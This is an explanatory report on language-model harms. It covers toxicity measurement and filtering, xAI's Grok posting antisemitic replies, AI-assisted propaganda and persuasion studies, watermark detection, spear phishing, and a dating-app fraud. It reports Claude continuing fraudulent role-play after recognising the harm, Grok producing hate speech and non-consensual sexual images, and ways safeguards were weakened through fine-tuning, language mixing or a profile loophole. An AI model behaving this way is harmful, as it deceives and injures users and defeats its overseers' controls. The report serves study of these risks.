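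No replacement for Perspective is ready. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and covers only seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen. OpenAI offers a free moderation service but can change the model behind it. Newer tools such as Llama Guard take a written policy as input, which makes them more flexible but lets each user redefine toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts, so later researchers will have a fixed set of scores to compare against.

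### Current chatbots and other languages

Modern chatbots have been further trained to refuse abusive requests, so asking them to finish a sentence reveals less than it did in 2020. Newer tests use conversations and direct requests. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025) tests six models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, in Singapore's low-resource languages, which have little training text. One task asks the models to write toxic tweets. The paper reports the percentage of outputs that are hateful, so its figures cannot be compared with a worst-of-25 score.

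Protection against toxic output is weaker outside English. In July 2026, The Jerusalem Post reported on a study of the most widely used chatbots by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that fights antisemitism. Every chatbot was worse at identifying and rejecting antisemitism in Persian than in English. This finding concerns how chatbots respond to prejudice rather than how often they produce it unprompted, but a model that fails to recognise an antisemitic claim may well repeat it.

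The Persian result fits a wider pattern. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) describes a test with 425,000 prompts in 17 languages, in which toxicity tended to be higher in languages with less available text and in larger models. Other studies in the survey found that models gave more unsafe answers in low-resource languages, even when users had no bad intentions, and that mixing languages within a request weakened refusals. Long conversations also made models sharply more vulnerable, so testing them only with single questions in English will make them look safer than they are.

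One cause is that developers teach models good behaviour with examples that come mostly from a few languages with plenty of text. Translating text into English to check it helps only partly, since translation can hide or introduce insults. Human judgment is needed too, because a word that is friendly in one community can be abusive in another. The RTP-LX test therefore uses prompts adapted by hand to 28 languages, and native speakers label the results. Dan and colleagues still find coverage uneven and evaluation methods fragmented. None of these tests estimates how often an ordinary user of a current chatbot encounters abuse.

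### Filters and the speech they remove

The most direct remedies are to remove toxic text from the training data or to filter the model's output. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tried both at DeepMind with a 1.4-billion-parameter model in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They trained the model on C4, then trained new versions on copies of C4 that excluded documents with high Perspective scores. The strictest filter kept only 22% of the documents. To filter output, they had the model generate up to four continuations and returned the first that a separate classifier scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none scored that low.

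| Method | Toxicity probability, harmless prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No added filter | 44% | 87% |
| Strictest data filter | 17% | 41% |
| Output filter | 5% | 31% |
| Both | 1% | 8% |

Human raters agreed that toxicity had fallen. But they judged most of the outputs from heavily filtered models that Perspective still scored above 0.75 to be harmless. This is expected when real toxicity becomes rare and the classifier keeps making its usual mistakes. Among outputs scoring above 0.5 from the model trained on the most strictly filtered data, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Lowering the scores further might mainly teach a model not to mention gay people.

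Strict data filtering also made the model worse at predicting text, by about as much as cutting its size to a third. The loss was greatest on text by or about some of the groups such filters are meant to protect. Before filtering, the model predicted sentences about actresses and actors equally well, but afterwards it was worse on those about actresses. Its predictions also worsened more for tweets in African-American English than for those in "White-Aligned English", the researchers' term for the comparison dialect.

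Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same thing with other techniques, all applied to a version of GPT-2. They measured perplexity, which can be thought of as the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so higher is worse. One technique, which steers the model away from toxicity as it writes, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-Aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English. Another technique, whose strength can be adjusted, raised that ratio to almost 400 at high strength.

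Xu and colleagues trace this to the labelled comments that the techniques learn from. Annotators who do not know African-American English often mistake it for abuse. And because so much abuse targets minorities, words such as "Muslim" appear in a large share of the toxic examples, so a classifier can learn to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity. A Black user may then have to change how they write for a chatbot to understand them. Microsoft's chatbot Zo would discuss Christianity but not Islam.

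Output filters seem gentler because they leave the model's parameters unchanged. However, a filter can block nearly all text on a subject with little effect on the usual measurements. Welbl and colleagues proved that if a filter accepts any given text with probability at least ε, it raises the model's average loss per token on a text of n tokens by at most −ln(ε)/n. For example, if a filter blocks 100-token passages about actresses 99 times out of 100, ε is 0.01 and the loss rises by at most 0.046, against a normal level of about 2.4.

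### Preference training and the use of bad data

In preference training, a person or another model compares two answers to the same request, and training then makes answers like the preferred one more likely. This is a standard step in making chatbots, and it raises the question of whether developers still need to clean the pretraining text so thoroughly.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested this by training small models, with about a billion parameters, partly on posts from 4chan, an anonymous message board known for hateful and extreme content. They kept the amount of clean text constant and added 4chan posts, up to 25% of the total. As expected, the untreated models became more toxic. On a test in which models continue statements about minority groups, the average toxicity score rose from 41 out of 100 with no 4chan text to 50 with 10%.

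After preference training, the order reversed. The model trained only on clean text scored 39, while the one trained with 10% 4chan data scored 27. Steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxicity, produced a similar reversal. Li, Chen and colleagues think that a model trained on more examples of abuse forms a more distinct internal representation of it, which later training can suppress without disturbing much else. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity identified toxic text more accurately in the model trained with 4chan data, which supports this explanation.

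This result is important, but I would be careful about applying it to a commercial chatbot. The models were tiny by current standards, the benefit shrank when the share of 4chan text went much above 10%, and ordinary fine-tuning on good examples gained little from that text. The scores came from Perspective, which is flawed, and the study did not test whether the treated models still handled minority dialects well. Still, the result weakens the assumption that cleaner data always produces a less toxic chatbot. Consistent with this, an earlier study of data filtering found that removing toxic text left models less able to recognise toxicity.

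### Extremist text on request

So far the abusive output has mostly been accidental, but some people want it. A model that can imitate any style can imitate a recruiter for a violent movement. Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse tested GPT-3 for this in 2020 and found it much better than GPT-2 at producing extremist text. The confident paragraph about the Wagner group's leader came from their study. Bender and colleagues note that all the examples McGuffie and Newhouse published came from their first or second attempt at a prompt, so the results did not depend on many retries. The study does not show whether anyone who read such text would have joined a movement.

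Someone with access to a model's parameters can also retrain it. When Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on toxic web documents, the chance that at least one of 25 unprompted outputs would be toxic rose from 33% to 93%. Safety training offers limited protection against this. Dan and colleagues describe an experiment in which fine-tuning on a small toxic dataset in one language also broke a model's safeguards in other languages. Even harmless fine-tuning to teach a model a new language has weakened its refusals. People also use models to harass particular individuals.

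### Grok's antisemitic posts

In the best-known recent case, the toxic output came from Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that replies publicly to users of his social network X. On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Some of these replies were unprovoked, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI suspended Grok's replies that evening.

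The first suspected cause was Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every request. Musk announced an improved Grok on 4 July. That weekend, xAI told it to treat media viewpoints as biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to PolitiFact. Users were complaining of a political slant before the worst posts spread, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that xAI removed the line about political incorrectness on 8 July.

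xAI's own explanation, which came with an apology a few days later, was different. It blamed a software update late on 7 July that had brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours. By removing instructions and rerunning the system, its staff had identified the lines responsible. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI said that these lines led Grok to match whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech, when it should have refused. Musk had put it more briefly on 9 July, calling Grok "too compliant to user prompts".

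The explanation is believable, because a pretrained model tends to continue in the tone of the text before it, and these instructions would have strengthened that tendency. It is also convenient for xAI, which ran the experiments itself and did not include the lines that journalists had noticed among those it blamed. The instructions also don't explain where the material came from. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that such models learn first from unfiltered online data. Both accounts can be true, because the instructions may have made the model likely to write posts that its training text had made possible.

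xAI had had a warning. In May 2025 Grok had engaged in Holocaust denial, and xAI had blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions and promised that nobody would be able to alter them again without review. A letter to the company, published as Senator Hickenlooper's office's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), asked what those checks had been and whether tests before either update had shown signs of trouble. Only after the July posts did xAI announce that it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). In August 2026, users again got Grok to post offensive messages, this time through a loophole involving profile descriptions on X, IBTimes UK (2026) reported.

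### Whether later precautions are enough

Bommasani and colleagues argue that a model able to produce toxic text may be tolerable in an application with good safeguards, and there are good reasons to agree. Moderators need software that recognises abuse, and a novelist may need a hateful character to sound hateful. Removing all the training text that a classifier flags as toxic also removes a good deal of harmless minority speech. If the results with 4chan data hold for larger models, training on some abusive text may even make it easier to reduce a chatbot's toxic output later.

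But this depends on the precautions working, whoever has to take them. If a chatbot would produce something toxic in 1% of its replies and a filter catches 95% of those, one reply in 2,000 is still toxic when it reaches the user. A service with 1.2 billion weekly users would send 600,000 toxic replies a week, even if each user got only one reply. The filter will probably do worse in Persian than in English, and tightening it will block more people who are only talking about themselves.

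Precautions written as a few lines of instructions are also easy to undo. xAI built Grok, wrote its instructions and ran the service, so it was well placed to prevent the July posts, but one update was enough to cause them. A company in that position can at least retest its chatbot after every change, in each language it serves, and switch it off when something goes wrong. The developer of an open-weight model can't switch off copies that others have downloaded, and anyone who downloads the model can leave the precautions out.

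## Disinformation and political persuasion

A toxicity filter offers little protection against propaganda, because most propaganda contains no abusive language. A chatbot can write a false report of a candidate's arrest that reads like ordinary news and insults nobody. Disinformation is false information that someone spreads in order to deceive. An influence operation is an organised, covert attempt to change opinions, usually through fake accounts or news sites that hide who runs them. It may use true statements as well as false ones.

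### Quality, cost and personalisation

Bommasani and colleagues predicted in 2021 that foundation models would make propaganda more convincing, cheaper, and easier to tailor to its audience.

Their argument about quality starts with language. A government that wants to pose as a local newspaper in another country needs people who write like locals. It can hire writers there, but any of them might find out who their employer is and tell a journalist. With a model that writes fluently in many languages, staff in its own country can do the work.

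To show what such campaigns cost, they cited a 2017 Russian operation that targeted Americans on a budget of $12.2 million, and a later campaign in which people in Russia paid American freelancers $75 to $200 per article. A model would make mistakes, but paying a few editors to correct them would cost less than commissioning the articles. The $12.2 million was the budget for a whole operation, while the freelancers' fees bought only text, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

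Russian posts about the war in Syria are an example of personalised propaganda. Posts aimed at Black Lives Matter activists suggested that the United States should leave Syria and attend to the problems of Black Americans. The same people adapted the message for Texans who wanted to secede. Writing each version by hand took time, whereas a model could produce one for every group, or even for every person.

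### What cheaper writing saves

The claim about cost is the easiest to work through. An editor who uses a model pays to generate and review every draft, including the ones that turn out to be useless, so:

cost per usable article = (generation + review) ÷ share accepted

Suppose a draft costs $0.05 to generate and $5 to review, and the editor accepts half the drafts. A usable article then costs $5.05 ÷ 0.5, or $10.10, compared with $100 for a freelancer. But the operation also has to distribute the article through fake accounts, websites or advertising. If distribution costs $400 per article, the 90% saving on writing reduces the total cost by 18%, from $500 to about $410.

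These inputs are illustrative, and only the freelancer's fee has any basis in a real campaign. Free generation would lower the cost of producing an article by only ten cents, because nearly all of that cost is the editor's time. If the editor accepted only one draft in ten, an article would cost $50.50 to produce, still about half the freelancer's price. Distribution makes the biggest difference, since cutting its cost from $400 to $40 per article would reduce the total by almost two-thirds.

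Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, made this kind of calculation for short social media posts. Job advertisements and press reports about Russian operations suggested wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and an output of 5 to 25 posts an hour, which gives an average of about $0.44 per post. In the notation of the paper, w is the hourly wage, L the number of posts a person writes in an hour, α how many times faster that person can review a draft than write one, IC the cost of running the model, and p the share of drafts that are usable. The model saves money when

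(w/αL + IC) ÷ p < w/L

Running the model costs so little that using it saves money roughly when α > 1/p, where α is how many times faster a person reviews drafts than writes them and p is the share of drafts that are usable. A person who reviews four times as fast as they write breaks even when one draft in four is usable.

Nobody knows the true value of α for propagandists, so Musser took a range of 2 to 10 from studies of programmers and drew 10,000 random combinations of all the inputs. On average, a model paid for itself once 25% of its drafts were usable (95% range 12% to 51%). If 75% were usable, the cost of writing fell by about two-thirds, saving around $3 million over ten million posts (range $430,000 to $9.4 million).

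Musser left distribution out of the calculation, and noted that maintaining a large stock of fake accounts often costs more than writing the posts. The calculation also omits gains in quality. Foreign operators have often revealed themselves by using clumsy idioms or posting the same text in many places, and a model makes both mistakes less often.

Bommasani and colleagues thought that most governments could afford to train their own models to produce propaganda, but Musser estimates that they would gain little from doing so. A propagandist could fine-tune an existing open model for about $600, while training a better one from scratch would cost $4.6 million and pay off only beyond roughly 410 million posts. Open models also limit what a developer can achieve by monitoring its customers. If propagandists' only alternative were human writers, catching about 4% of their requests would make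 the developer's model not worth using. If they can switch to an open model that is nearly as good, they will do so long before monitoring becomes that expensive for them.

Cheaper writing may matter more to newcomers than to established operations. C. Shawn Eib, head of investigations at the disinformation-detection company Alethea, said in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that generative AI had lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to offer disinformation services. Government offices feel less pressure to save money. Musser suggests that a department whose standing depends on the size of its staff might even avoid a tool that replaces staff.

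### Experiments on persuasion

AI-generated text is useful to a propagandist only if it persuades people. Goldstein and colleagues ran an early test of this in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), using six English-language articles that investigators had traced to probable Iranian or Russian covert campaigns. They had GPT-3 write three articles on each topic, dropped those that were much longer or shorter than the originals, and measured agreement with the articles' claims among more than 8,000 American adults. The model's articles were almost as persuasive as the real propaganda, according to Udayavani's *AI-generated propaganda as effective as original propaganda, finds new study* (2024). When a person edited the instructions or picked the best results, the model's articles were at least as persuasive as the originals, according to the researchers' policy brief for Stanford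 HAI (2024), the university's AI institute.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much conversations with language models change political opinions. In the study, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models for an average of nine minutes, and rated it again. Their results were compared with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Talking to GPT-4o changed people's ratings 41% more than reading a 200-word message by the same model, and more than a third of the conversations' effect remained a month later.

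They then varied the models and their instructions to find out what made them persuasive. Using ten times as much computation in training helped a little, adding about 1.6 points. Further training could matter more, as two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI released seven months apart differed by 3.5 points. In another test, a second model rated a dozen candidate replies for persuasiveness and chose the highest-rated one. This raised a small open model from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o. A propagandist therefore doesn't need the largest model or its developer's permission.

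Instructing the model to supply facts and evidence was most effective, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be persuasive. Telling it to appeal to people's moral values, or to encourage them to talk about their experiences as a sympathetic canvasser would, was less effective than the simple instruction. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

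Personalisation added less than half a point on average, and never more than one, even when the model had a participant's age, gender, politics and stated reasons. This is the weakest of the three predictions from 2021, at least in the form tested here. However, a model that knows nothing about a person in advance can still respond to what that person says, so the comparison group already had some personalisation. The Syria posts also differed from this test because they used a separate argument for each movement and were written as if by one of its members.

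### The cost in accuracy

The most persuasive models and instructions also produced more false statements. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had a model with web access check 466,769 claims, and professional fact-checkers checked a sample of its verdicts. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. For the newer version of GPT-4o, 62% were accurate when it was instructed to supply facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions.

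False claims do not seem to make a model more persuasive. When one model was told to make up information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. A more likely explanation for the inaccuracy is that a model asked for many facts runs out of accurate ones and starts adding inaccurate ones. People still receive the false claims, whatever the cause. A chatbot built with every effective technique at once shifted opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, and almost 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

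### Chatbots against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how persuasive people and models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are. Its four experiments included 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In the experiments on political opinions, participants did not choose whether they talked to a person or a model, and the control group had a neutral chat about a non-political topic.

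| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The human debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some later trained with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

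The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to human speed and length. It normally answered in under a second with nearly 300 words, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Under these limits, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the human and AI groups in the experiment, the number of claims closely tracked how persuasive each group was.

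Participants were also poor at spotting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt lied to. Readers' judgment is therefore a weak safeguard, and responsibility for accuracy rests mostly with whoever builds and instructs the chatbot.

### Persuasion outside a survey

These experiments don't measure influence on an election. The participants were paid to have a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and few voters will listen to a stranger argue about housing policy for that long. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect.

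The number of people who talk to a campaign's chatbot matters far more than whether it is more persuasive than a debating champion. If a campaign invited a million people to chat with its AI, 1% accepted, and they were as easy to persuade as the paid participants, a rough calculation suggests that average opinion among the million would shift by about 0.13 points on the day and 0.02 points some months later. The campaign could do better by reaching undecided voters just before they vote, or worse if the people who accept already agree with it.

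The same team also tested whether AI could change what people do, which is harder than changing their answers. After a conversation with an AI or a professional fundraiser, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. University of Zurich researchers tested persuasion on Reddit users who didn't know they were in an experiment, an approach that comes closer to ordinary life but raises serious ethical problems.

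Evidence from real campaigns is also inconclusive. At its height during the 2016 American election, Russia's operation employed 400 people and published almost 1,000 items a week, and it reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users. Researchers still disagree about what it achieved, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2025). If the effect of the best-documented operation is still uncertain after years of study, the effect of a small, recent one that used a chatbot will be even harder to assess.

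The companies that run popular chatbots are an exception to the argument about reach. Their users already talk to the chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, without having to be paid. A company that trained its chatbot to favour one side would already have the audience that propagandists lack.

### Operations that used language models

The best evidence on how a model changes a working propaganda outlet comes from DCWeekly.org, a site in a Russian-backed network that the BBC and Clemson University researchers exposed in December 2023. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack and colleagues (2025) compared the site's articles from before and after its operators adopted generative AI. Output doubled, based on nearly 23,000 articles, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*. The site also covered a wider range of subjects after the change,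 and in a survey experiment the later articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

This evidence from a real operation supports the predictions about cost and quality, but it covers only one site. The operators may also have received more money or new orders at about the same time, which a before-and-after comparison can't rule out. The doubling of articles also doesn't show that readership doubled.

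Model builders can see a different part of the process, because operators type their plans into the chatbot. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report from Claude's maker, Anthropic, describes nine influence operations that the company disrupted. Anthropic rated eight of them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (a single community on a single platform) to six.

| Operation, as Anthropic describes it | Some of what the operators made | Category |
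|---|---|---|
| Political posts in Kenya | Batches of 50 posts posing as ordinary citizens' comments | 1 |
| A French advertising agency's network | At least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites | 2 |
| A commercial platform aimed at Malaysian voters | About 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site | 2 |
| An exiled Iranian opposition group | Messages impersonating a real activist | 2 |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | At least 300 false stories and 1,500 headlines | 3 |
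| Three Iranian state-aligned institutions | Campaign manuals, personas and posts | 3 |
| An operation directed from the United Arab Emirates | Testimony written for United Nations speakers | 3 |
| A Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Daily content for an FM radio station | 4 |

In the ninth case, which has no rating, people used Claude to prepare material for Russian state media. Some of it aired, and one Telegram post that Anthropic could match exactly had about 2,000 views.

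The cases in the table support the argument about distribution. The French network had thousands of articles in about 20 languages but hardly any readers. The Russian operation in the Central African Republic reached real listeners because it had a radio station, which the mercenary company Wagner had set up in 2017. Anthropic found that most of the material it traced drew little or no genuine engagement, and that the widest reach came through state media.

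Some operators also used Claude to cut the cost of work other than writing. In the Malaysian case, Claude helped build the software that ran the fake accounts, including a routine that made new accounts look established before they posted propaganda. Other operators had it draft employment contracts and score their staff. The cost model above assumed a fixed distribution cost of $400 per article. If a language model could also halve that cost, the total would fall to about $210 instead of $410, and most of the saving would come from distribution rather than writing.

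In the Iranian opposition case, the operators had Claude study about 8,400 of an activist's Telegram posts, then used it to hold live conversations with his contacts in his style. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to Claude. Knowing a stranger's age and politics may add less than a point to persuasion in an experiment, but when a message seems to come from a friend, the recipient already trusts the sender. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments, which paired strangers, do not cover persuasion within existing relationships.

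Other companies' reports are broadly consistent. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers four covert influence operations and notes that operators typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts. Its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of banned ChatGPT accounts, probably from China. Its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.

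### What builders choose to publish

Builders decide which of these cases the public hears about. Anthropic states that its cases are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical misuse, so nine cases in eight months doesn't show how common such operations are. Their low reach may also be misleading, because Anthropic interrupted several operations before they could build an audience, and more skilful operators may have escaped notice. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers will not appear in a builder's report.

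The companies also have reputations to protect. Anthropic published its report while it was planning to sell shares to the public, as the American broadcaster WDBO noted, and catching propagandists makes a company look vigilant. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the American debates about AI that the Chinese accounts were trying to influence. These interests are no reason to think the cases are false. An outside group that investigates Wagner's activities tipped Anthropic off about the radio operation and independently confirmed who was involved, but outsiders can't check what the companies left out.

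Companies that look only for covert propaganda also miss open uses of AI. A separate study, also called *Generative Propaganda*, drew on interviews with political consultants, influencers and advertisers in India, and with fact-checkers, journalists and officials there and in Taiwan. The Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade people rather than deceive them. They often made their use of AI obvious, which reduced their legal and reputational risks.

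### Detecting generated text

Bommasani and colleagues expected models to defeat the usual ways of exposing fake accounts and sites. Investigators used to search for a profile photo and find it on a dating site, or search for a sentence and find the article it was copied from. A generated face or article has no original to find. Several of the operations in Anthropic's report used generated profile photos, and the French network rewrote real journalists' stories for its own sites.

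The same 2021 chapter expressed hope that foundation models would also make strong detectors. A trained model can pick up statistical patterns in generated text, and an adaptable one might learn to spot new tactics from a few examples and to recognise how harmful material spreads. Social media companies have more money than most propagandists and could afford the best detectors.

Distinguishing generated text from human text has proved an unreliable way of identifying disinformation. In several of Anthropic's cases, operators asked Claude to remove the marks of automated writing, and human editing removes more of them. Even a perfect detector would not reliably separate propaganda from honest posts, because many honest people write with AI and many propagandists don't. Bommasani and colleagues foresaw that detectors would wrongly flag harmless writing and that the people affected would struggle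 to get those decisions reversed.

Watermarks are meant to make generated text easier to recognise. In a common design, the software uses a secret key to split the vocabulary in half before each word, then nudges the model towards one half. In human writing, about 50% of the words come from the favoured half by chance. If 140 words in a 200-word article do, the probability of a coincidence is less than one in ten million, and the key's owner can be confident that the model wrote it.

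Short posts are much harder to classify. In a 40-word post, the same 70% share means 28 favoured words, which about 0.8% of human posts would reach by chance. On a platform with ten million human posts a day, that would produce about 80,000 false alarms daily. Requiring a higher share would reduce false alarms but miss more of the generated posts.

A watermark also needs the cooperation of whoever runs the model. Musser described the methods available in 2023 as "shallow", because they sat on top of a finished model and a user could easily remove them. Researchers did not yet know whether a watermark could survive fine-tuning. Since the same analysis suggests that large operations will save money by fine-tuning an open model, watermarks are weakest against the operators who produce the most text.

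Even reliable detection of AI-generated messages might not reduce their influence. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. Such a label also doesn't show who paid for the message, which is the important secret in a covert operation.

Looking at how operators behave has worked better. On 11 September 2025, the French network's supposedly independent sites published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, revealing that they were connected. The sites also shared hosting, which let investigators trace about 70 of them to one account. In Bangladesh, the operator had named a program "fake_news_3.py" and written that "no one knows the news is fake". The company running the model could see this in the requests, though few readers of the finished stories could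 have known it.

The hope that Bommasani and colleagues expressed in 2021 has partly come true, but at an earlier stage than they had in mind. Developers can check users' requests for deceptive intent before anything is published. Once the material leaves the chatbot, developers lose track of it, and only social media platforms can see how it spreads. Defenders therefore depend on one another for information. Anthropic, for example, found the Kenyan operation through a tip from OpenAI. Axios reported in August 2025 that the FBI, the US State Department and the cybersecurity agency CISA had all cut the offices that exchanged such information with companies.

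## Fraud, harassment, surveillance and technical attacks

A lack of readers limited most of the influence operations, but fraud, harassment and technical attacks don't need a large audience. A fraudster can live off a few people who believe a story for long enough to pay, harassment may have only one target, and one weak password can let an intruder into a company's network.

In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues listed fraud, illegitimate surveillance, and help with code for cyberattacks or weapons among the malicious uses of language models. The attacker always has to supply something, such as a victim's photograph, stolen login details or a laboratory, and the model does part of the remaining work. How much danger the model adds depends on whether that part was the attacker's main obstacle.

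### Phishing

In phishing, a fraudster sends a message that seems to come from a bank, a colleague or a delivery company, hoping that the recipient will click a link or reveal a password. Sending the same message to a million people costs almost nothing, but most of them ignore it. Spear phishing, in which each message is written for one person and includes details of their job and interests, works much better, but it used to be expensive because somebody had to research each victim.

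In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could both research targets and write the phishing emails. They sent emails to 101 volunteers and counted how many clicked the link.

| Type of email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
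| Researched and written by AI alone | 54% |
| AI, with a person making corrections | 56% |

With about 25 people in each group, the 54% figures have a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so the experiment can't show that AI is exactly as good as an expert. But the gap between 12% and 54% is probably too wide to be chance. The model did the work that made spear phishing expensive, though the fraudster still had to choose the victims.

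A click alone doesn't cause a loss. The fraudster has to get the message past spam filters before the click, then obtain a password or a payment and move the money before a bank can recover it. A better email might help with the spam filters, but it doesn't help with the later steps.

Official figures show the scale of internet crime but little about AI's role in it. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received reports of $16.6 billion in losses in 2024, a third more than in 2023, with most of the total coming from fraud. But reported losses had already grown from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, and ChatGPT was released only at the end of November 2022. Other factors caused that earlier growth and may have caused much of the later growth too. Many victims never report their losses, and those who do often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote to them.

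### Long conversations with victims

Some frauds need weeks of conversation before the victim trusts the fraudster enough to pay. The conversation is worth starting only if

chance that the victim pays × average payment > cost of the conversation

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in 200 people a fraudster talks to eventually pays $1,000, so each conversation brings in $5 on average. If a worker earning $2 an hour spends five hours on each conversation, the fraudster loses $5. If a model does the same job for 50 cents, the fraudster makes $4.50. Models could therefore change who is targeted, because fraudsters who pay for labour have to concentrate on the most promising victims, but with a model they can afford to try nearly everyone.

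Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio had used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them, although the studio advertised the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, at least 25,000 real people talked to more than 4,700 invented ones, and Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages. At one message every 30 seconds, human workers would need nearly 20,000 hours to write that many, which is about 250 people working full time for two weeks.

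The studio made money by limiting each user's messages and charging for more. It didn't need to steal a password or persuade anyone to make a large transfer, so it avoided some of the hardest parts of fraud. Each user might lose only a little and never discover the fraud. Anthropic counted conversations rather than losses, so the financial harm is unknown.

Claude could not make live video calls or provide social media follows to show users that a profile belonged to a real person, so the studio recruited people to do this. It mixed their profiles in with the invented ones, at a ratio of about one to three, and paid them by the message, call or follow. Their presence made the whole app look authentic, including the invented profiles.

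The fraud was also hard to recognise from inside a conversation. Claude's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and neither the charges nor the false advertising appeared in the exchanges. In nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude stayed in character. In a few, Claude identified the harm in its written reasoning but continued anyway, including when users said they were seriously ill or in acute distress. A lonely person could enjoy a similar conversation on an honest companion app, where the main difference is that users know they are talking to a machine.

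### Harassment and sexual deepfakes

Fake images can be used to harass people even when they deceive no one. In their 2021 chapter on misuse, Bommasani and colleagues cited the case of Rana Ayyub, an Indian investigative journalist. Someone had placed her face on the body of a woman in a pornographic video. The video spread, and she withdrew from public life for months. A label saying "made with AI" would have helped her very little, because knowing that a picture is fake does not undo the humiliation.

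Making a convincing fake video in 2018, when Ayyub was attacked, took some technical knowledge and many pictures of the victim. With a current image model, an attacker needs only one photograph and a one-sentence prompt, so people who would never have learned to edit a video, including schoolchildren, can now commit this kind of abuse.

Grok let users of a popular service make sexualised images of other people with very little effort. Around the end of December 2025, users of X began replying to women's photographs with requests for Grok to undress them or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly, often directly under the woman's own picture. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample of images and estimated that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, or about 190 a minute. It estimated that about 23,000 of them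 appeared to show children.

The estimate is uncertain, and it counts all sexualised images of people, not only those made without consent. Some users may have asked for pictures of themselves or of people who did not exist. But even if only one image in ten showed a real person who had not consented, that would be about 300,000 images in less than two weeks.

Regulators responded within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January 2026, and the European Commission opened one on 26 January. X first allowed only paying subscribers to generate images through Grok's replies, and then said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The first measure reduced the number of people who could make abusive images and gave X a record of who had paid,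 but any subscriber could still make them.

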